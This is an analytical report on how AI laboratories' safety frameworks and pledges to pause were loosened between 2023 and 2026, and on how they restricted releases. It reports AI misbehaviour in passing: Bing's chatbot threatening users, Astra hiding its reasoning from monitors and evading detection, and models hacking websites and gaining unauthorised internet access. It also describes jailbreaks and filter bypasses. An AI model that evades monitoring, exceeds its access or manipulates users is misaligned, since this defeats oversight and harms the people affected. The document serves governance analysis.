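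This was a reversal by the standard set at the start of this report. A competitor had now released a chatbot, and people loved it. But chatbots still invented facts, and no new evidence had shown them to be safer.

Microsoft moved even faster, adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. The chatbot used an early version of OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, and sometimes called itself Sydney. Within days it had threatened users who provoked it, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. Users in India had already complained of hostile replies when Microsoft tested versions of the chatbot there in late 2022. Microsoft later admitted that a safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed some of those tests beforehand.

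On 17 February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five questions, because long conversations seemed to confuse the model. It began loosening the limit four days later. This was a milder response than in 2016, when Microsoft shut down a less capable chatbot, Tay, within a day because users had taught it to post racist remarks. Tay was only an experiment, while Bing gave Microsoft its best chance in years to take customers from Google.

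Laboratories generally kept the precautions that also protected their business, but they mostly stopped holding back whole products, which would have lost them customers. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it under its own name on 14 March 2023, and it kept the weights secret. It also withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic released Claude on the same day, reasoning that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

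The laboratories also did not know precisely what they were releasing. A week after GPT-4 came out, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what it could do (quoted in Willison's *4 items tagged “jackclark”*).

### The letter asking for a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter in which it asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. No company had yet published a frontier safety framework. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including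 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

No major laboratory paused. In April Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI had only just finished GPT-4 and was still building on it, so the delay was not a response to the letter. Google merged its two main AI laboratories the same month, and by May it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Anthropic, meanwhile, was seeking money for a model many times more capable than any then available.

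The refusal is weak evidence of recklessness, because GPT-4 was not close to causing a catastrophe and, as Amodei later argued, researchers might have learned little from a pause that early. It does show that the laboratories would not pause for six months to prepare. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to any action.

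Anyone whose models were weaker than GPT-4 could also sign the letter without giving up much, since a pause would have held back only the leaders. Stability AI's chief executive signed, and his company released new language models in April. Musk had registered an AI company about two weeks before the letter appeared. The company released its first chatbot, Grok, that November. Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk could have trained it during the pause without breaking the letter's terms.

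## What became of AI laboratories' written promises to stop?

None of the leading laboratories paused when the open letter asked them to in March 2023. By the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each written down conditions under which they would stop. These conditions appeared in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both are frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability thresholds to required safeguards. OpenAI (2023) introduced its framework by repeating Altman's point from that February that the company was taking more care as its systems neared AGI. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had such a framework, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

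### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps:

1. The developer describes a capability threshold. One example is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for signs that they are near the threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule this out, the model must have certain safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's weights.
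4. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the release or stops training until they are.

The last step, the promise to stop, only helps if the tests give enough warning. Anthropic's first policy required tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It also required the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger threshold. Because this margin was larger than the interval between tests, at least one test had to fall within it.

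Nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin. Anthropic admits in its public record of policy changes (2026) that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the margin. It dropped the requirement in October 2024.

### Anthropic's promise and its exceptions

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

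Anthropic's promise always had an exception for rivals, though at first it was very narrow. Williams and Freund quote the original wording, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate the danger.

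Anthropic loosened other parts of its policy as its models improved. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Its reason was that weapon-makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. That may well be true, but Anthropic reached this conclusion about a week before it first had to meet the standard.

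### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic divided its old requirements into plans it would carry out whatever its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

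Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change did not immediately make anything less safe. It affected models Anthropic had not yet built. For example, the old policy would have required stronger security against theft by hostile governments once models became more capable, while the new policy only recommended it.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had made the risk of the model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus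 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

### When does Anthropic still promise to delay?

Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations, described in an appendix on competitors. In both, it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model.

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
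- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

This leaves out a close race against at least one careless rival. In such a race, a promise to delay would be hardest to keep and might not lower the total risk.

The evidence that Anthropic requires is also hard to get. If it has five rivals and is 90 percent sure about the precautions of each, it can be only 59 percent sure about all five (0.9⁵), assuming these judgments are independent. One secretive competitor is enough to prevent the second promise from ever applying.

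"Highly capable" also sets a high bar, because it refers to AI that can automate AI research. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would not trigger either promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July 2026, gives two ways to reach the bar. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or overall AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If models' effective compute normally grows ninefold each year, doubling the speed means it grows 81-fold in a year.

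The July revision clarified that only the overall speed of progress counts. If the rate of progress from other sources halved while AI tools doubled what remained, the overall speed would be unchanged and the threshold would not be crossed, even though half of all progress would then depend on AI. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue steadily instead of speeding up, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But progress could still speed up if the other sources recovered, and by then the tools would already be very powerful.

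After readers asked about pauses, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it was still free to pause in other circumstances. It now says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when neither promise applies. That is a statement of intent, and nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. Stronger models had also arrived by the time such trials finished.

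Anthropic had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements by itself. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

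These reasons rested on an argument about rivals. Anthropic wrote that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's first two reasons count against the expectation that as danger gets closer, it becomes easier to see and brings people together. The company had based its policy partly on that expectation but found that stronger models did not bring clearer evidence or quicker government action. It found this before the incidents of summer 2026, which did change the political mood.

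### Was it ever a constraint?

Critics reply that a promise matters only when the company that made it would rather break it. A company gives up nothing by promising in 2023 to stop at a threshold it may reach in 2026. If it withdraws the promise as the threshold comes near, the promise never limited what the company did, and it misled anyone who relied on it, such as an employee who joined because of it or a legislator who thought regulation less urgent.

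The policy seems to have placed some burdens on Anthropic, which the company described as reasonable. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters against biological weapons, and it applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 although it was not certain that its model needed them. But the policy never forced Anthropic to stop training a model, and the company withdrew its commitment to stop before anyone could see whether it would honour it.

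Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to think it was defensible. They had never thought a pause was likely. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the exception for rivals, it would have had a similar incentive to argue that its own models added little risk. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave it in the policy.

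That is a good argument for honesty, but the promise still had some value. Williams and Freund also point out that a company that paused would have made a sacrifice, so its warning would have been believable and might have persuaded governments to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but carries on would be much easier to ignore. They thought Anthropic had campaigned too little for regulation, given that it considered collective action the main problem.

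Anthropic later delayed a release although no general promise required it to. In November 2026 it held back its next model for six weeks (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A company can be more careful than its policy requires, but outsiders cannot count on that extra care.

### OpenAI reaches the level where it had promised to halt

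In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, kept two capability levels. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of severe threat, such as by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that at the Critical level it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" that met a Critical standard.

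The word "specified" matters because a company can specify a safeguard much faster than it can build one. Elsewhere OpenAI set a more demanding requirement, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model. But OpenAI's executives decide what is sufficient, on the advice of an internal group. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough even for the lower level's safeguards against misuse.

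OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50 percent. Under the last condition alone, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51 percent. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but it becomes easier to satisfy once a less protected model is available, because people who want to cause harm can already use it. If every developer had such a clause, standards could fall almost to the level of the least careful company, though no lower.

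At the same time, OpenAI stopped using the framework to track whether models could manipulate people, and said it would handle this through its other policies. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was glad overall that the company had updated the document.

OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, but it did not do so. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. It introduced stricter security and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework.

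On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical under the April 2025 framework, which the company was still using. OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because it specified new safeguards as soon as it suspected it needed them. But it wrote the standard for Critical models when it already had such a model and was under pressure to continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dated from 2023.

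OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Its latest account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), describes them by stage, from research to internal use to public release. Accounts also differ on who carries out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

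### Google DeepMind, Meta and promises that depend on others

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put further development or release on hold, or take other measures such as more precise tests. The first version therefore already gave the company an alternative to stopping. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

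Meta adopted a framework in the same month, almost a year and a half after Anthropic. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. However, a model met that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a model would no longer meet it once a competitor had released one that could enable the same catastrophe. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change as AI improves.

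At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all four companies also joined other developers in pledging to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that pledge because it allows the company to continue when it considers the risk high but the benefits greater.

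Promises that depend on what rivals do can still be useful if firms can see each other's actions, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The laboratories mostly lack a way to check, so each can honestly say that it is ready to be careful as soon as the others are, and none has to go first.

### Less promised, more disclosed

While they loosened their promises, the laboratories accepted new duties to explain themselves.

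| Change | Looser promise | New disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every six months, not every three; a wider exception for rivals | Public overviews of its capability and safeguard reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may fall if a rival is less careful | Must announce any such change |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No general commitment to stop | Risk reports every three to six months; a public roadmap of safety goals |
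| Anthropic, July 2026 | A narrower definition of automated research; fewer staff see the full risk reports | Must disclose that it has removed material from a public report |

Anthropic's risk reports must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the report. The reports also cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misbehaving models on eight separate claims and lists reasons why it might be wrong, including that Anthropic's models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

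Disclosure takes staff time and could embarrass the company, so it counts as a modest form of caution. It gives employees, journalists and governments something to check. But unlike a safeguard, it lowers a risk only if somebody reacts to it.

Anthropic also remains the main judge of its own work, which Williams and Freund describe as "grading its own homework". It must obtain an outside review only if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information or, since April 2026, if the Trust asks for one.

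The roadmap has produced some results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Other goals were easier. One required Anthropic only to launch ambitious security research projects, which it did. Anthropic describes all these goals as achievable and not as hard commitments, so meeting them is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required something painful.

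### What the law requires

Governments have since turned parts of the frameworks into law. The duties below apply mainly to the largest developers.

| Place | Starts | Main duties | Must a developer stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
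| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| European Union | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | In some cases |

Among the states, New York came closest to requiring restraint. Its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, summarizes the state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits.

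California requires a developer to follow its own published framework, which can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to follow than a strict one. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so violating its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

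The European Union goes further. Companies can show they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, in which they agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the nearest thing to a legal duty to stop, although the developer chooses the standard and is the first to judge whether the model meets it. Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Restricting sales in Europe would not by itself prevent a company from training the model elsewhere.

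In November 2026 Amodei proposed American legislation that would go beyond disclosure by requiring testing and audits, placing independent evaluators inside the companies, and setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had already planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A legal speed limit would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to stop.

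## Did AI laboratories restrict release when a model reached a threshold?

From May 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI thought a model might have crossed one of their own danger thresholds, they usually added safeguards and released it. The main exception was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026. Nine weeks later, the company put a similar model on general sale with filters.

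### Filters against biological weapons

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the precautions its policy required for models that could help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did. It had started preparing the precautions after deciding that its previous model did not need them.

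Some of the protections targeted misuse. Classifiers, separate AI systems that check questions and answers in real time, blocked extended help with making weapons. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve gas sarin. Other protections targeted theft of the model's weights. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives staff time to notice a theft. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to copy.

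ASL-3 used some of Anthropic's computing power and annoyed users whose harmless questions it blocked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from the start of ASL-3 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors tested and rated Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed for eleven months.

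Anthropic then used a Claude model to search the exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic reported this itself in August 2026, and admitted that other gaps it did not know about were now more likely.

OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for biological capability on 17 July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and a computer. In the safety document published with the product, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as if it could. Its safeguards included a classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a second AI model that checked whether they were dangerous. Paying customers began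 getting access the same day, so these precautions lost OpenAI few sales. It applied similar safeguards to GPT-5 in August.

Google was also close to a threshold that year. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's early warning level for cyberattacks. Google released it, sped up its work on safeguards, and warned that a version due within months might reach the threshold. None of the three companies had withheld its model. Newman and colleagues argued that companies had to become willing to refuse a release, and that independent bodies should help decide when.

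### Claude Mythos Preview

In late March 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a much stronger model. Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement that described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". On 7 April Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because of misuse it could only predict, whereas Anthropic had seen its Mythos Preview model produce working attacks. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to software makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model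 also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that can later prove what the company knew and when. In 1939, Szilard had wanted to use submission dates for the same purpose with secret fission papers.

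Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, as the security blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). No written promise therefore required the company's strictest limit on a release, which it imposed based on its judgment at the time.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and gave up any revenue from a public release. It probably sacrificed less than this suggests, because free use costs a company less than its list price and Anthropic may not have had enough computers to serve everyone. In June it was still rationing a cheaper model of the same class because it lacked capacity. Anthropic also got a great deal of attention, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. Even so, independent experts could check the repaired flaws, and the software developer Simon Willison supported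 the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

A few contractors got around the restriction by exploiting a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of confirming a tip, The Next Web reports. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

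### General release behind filters

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only vetted organizations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had some filters removed. If a classifier detected that a Fable user was asking about hacking, or in most cases about biology or chemistry, an older model answered instead. The filters also covered distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers.

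Outside testers paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that disables a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic concedes in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that preventing such tricks completely is probably impossible. The company aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they succeeded.

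These safeguards placed a heavier burden on Anthropic and its customers than the ASL-3 safeguards had. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on them, and it started keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which some of those customers disliked. The filters diverted a request, often a harmless one, in up to one session in twenty. Some filters also protected Anthropic's business by targeting distillation, which helps competitors. Others limited how far Fable would help people develop frontier language models, and at first Anthropic did not tell users when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized after complaints and made those limits visible.

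Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better filters. The June release was consistent with that, and replaced one safeguard with another. But nine weeks is a short time to repair thousands of flaws, and Anthropic admitted that it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner. Mythos itself has stayed restricted. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

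### What the government did in June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control that people sometimes describe as the White House pausing an AI deployment.

In May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI security, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without a settled process, the White House would improvise when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It invited developers to show the government their models before release, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly disclaimed any intention to make them get permission.

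Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, so most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic.

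The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had protested that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process.

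Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

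The government treated OpenAI more gently and intervened before release. At its request, OpenAI limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved customers one at a time. According to Quartz (2026), the general release followed on 9 July, after the administration agreed to it. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the norm.

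If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government recalled a heavily filtered model over a capability that less protected models also had. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether developers become more careful on their own. It did give them a new reason to be careful, because a release that alarmed officials could now cost them weeks of sales.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In another evaluation it built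 a chain of attacks that could take over a computer when someone opened a file in a web browser. The benchmark scores reflect the wider access that OpenAI planned for defenders, so they do not show what ordinary customers could do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Selected organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The ordinary version would review code for weaknesses but not write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills at first.

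OpenAI began selling Astra, a model in its most dangerous category, to ordinary customers almost at once because it judged its safeguards to be sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used known tricks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added filters outside the model and watched for suspicious accounts.

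OpenAI released Astra several weeks later than it otherwise would have. Monitoring all the work in which Astra uses tools also has a "significant compute cost", and the monitor can halt a customer's task by mistake. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, which weakens this safeguard. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. By 29 September the model was also running Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents.

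Between April and September 2026, the leading laboratories built far better filters, but they also went from withholding their best hacking models from the public to selling them by subscription. They were clearly more cautious than in 2025 in absolute terms, but they may well have become less cautious relative to how dangerous their models were.

### Models with fewer restrictions

A restriction protects people only while nobody else offers the same ability without one. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety test results, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly. xAI published some results in August.

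Open-weight models are harder to restrict because anyone who downloads them can run them without the developer's filters. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the findings in the Amazon report, so recalling Fable 5 could not remove the ability that had prompted the recall. The flaws in the report were minor, so reproducing them does not show that Kimi K2.7 matches Mythos.

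OpenAI took some care before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in the summer of 2025. Altman postponed the release for more safety tests. OpenAI then trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, found that it stayed below the High level, and released the original. The test was sensible, but it could cover only the retraining methods OpenAI knew about, and the weights will still be available when people find better methods.

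In April, Anthropic expected abilities like Mythos's to spread soon to less careful developers. Withholding such a model can still do lasting good if software makers use the time to repair their systems. A delay achieves less against biological weapons, because nobody can protect whole populations from unknown viruses in a few months.

### Withheld from the public but used inside

On 14 August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that staff used it heavily for programming and producing data, and that the company had no plan to release it. Anthropic did not say that danger was the reason for what looks like the strictest restriction of all. It told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend to sell.

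The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought Model 2 might be too specialized to sell, too dangerous, or too helpful to competitors. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. An analyst quoted by Axios objected that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic kept improving its internal models, Anthropic would probably reach AGI first.

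Critics of limited release argue that it makes misuse by outsiders harder but leaves the main danger in place. A model can still act against its developer's wishes inside the company or speed up work on a more dangerous successor, and thieves can still steal an unreleased model's weights.

The incidents of 2026 support the critics. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests, so no limit on public release would have prevented the attack. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to check.

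Limiting release still has some value. A company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, and it has to use a model internally to learn how to make it safe. But employees also work with the company's code, its training systems and sometimes the weights, so a misbehaving model can do more damage inside the company. Outsiders also know less about internal use. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, accuses the company of missing its own 30-day deadline for explaining the risks of using Mythos internally.

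OpenAI acknowledged that unauthorized actions by a model are a danger during development as well as after release, and by September it required models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them. Anthropic's staff were relying on Model 2 although it had not been through the full set of tests that the company runs before a release.

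## Did AI laboratories slow development itself in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed or delayed training for weeks in the summer of 2026, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model. Developers have to take such steps to reduce the danger of a model misbehaving inside the company building it, which limits on release don't address. Neither company stopped work altogether, and both released new models around the beginning of September.

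Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practises tasks such as programming in artificial settings called environments and earns a reward when it succeeds. RL makes a model better at acting on its own but can also teach it to cheat. A company can pause one stage and continue the other, so "paused training" may describe a large slowdown or a small one.

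### Talk of a pause

On 4 June Anthropic wrote in a blog post that everyone would be better off if AI development could be slowed or briefly halted, because people might lose control of such rapidly improving systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to help build the systems that a credible slowdown would need, but did not say how. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules.

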